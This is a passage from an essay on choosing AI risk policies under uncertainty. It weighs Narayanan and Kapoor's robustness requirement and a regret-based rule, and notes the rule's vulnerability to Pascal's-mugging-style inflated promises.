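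Narayanan and Kapoor have a stricter requirement, that policies suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The modest measure fails this test because it is about 1 unit worse than doing nothing if the mechanism is unsound. It would pass if it had another benefit worth more than that, such as protecting companies from ordinary hackers. The same reader who questioned their confidence asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. Measures that meet the requirement are a good place to start, but they may do too little if the mechanism is sound.

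Fildes and Kourentzes reached a similar view about climate policy. They expected forecasts over the next few decades to remain very uncertain and wanted the debate to move from single forecasts to policies that would work across the range of outcomes.

A serious weakness of the regret rule is that it ignores w, so it recommends the modest measure even if the chance that the mechanism is sound is one in a billion. The mugger could exploit this by adding an enormous promise to the table. People still have to decide which mechanisms are credible enough to include before using the rule.
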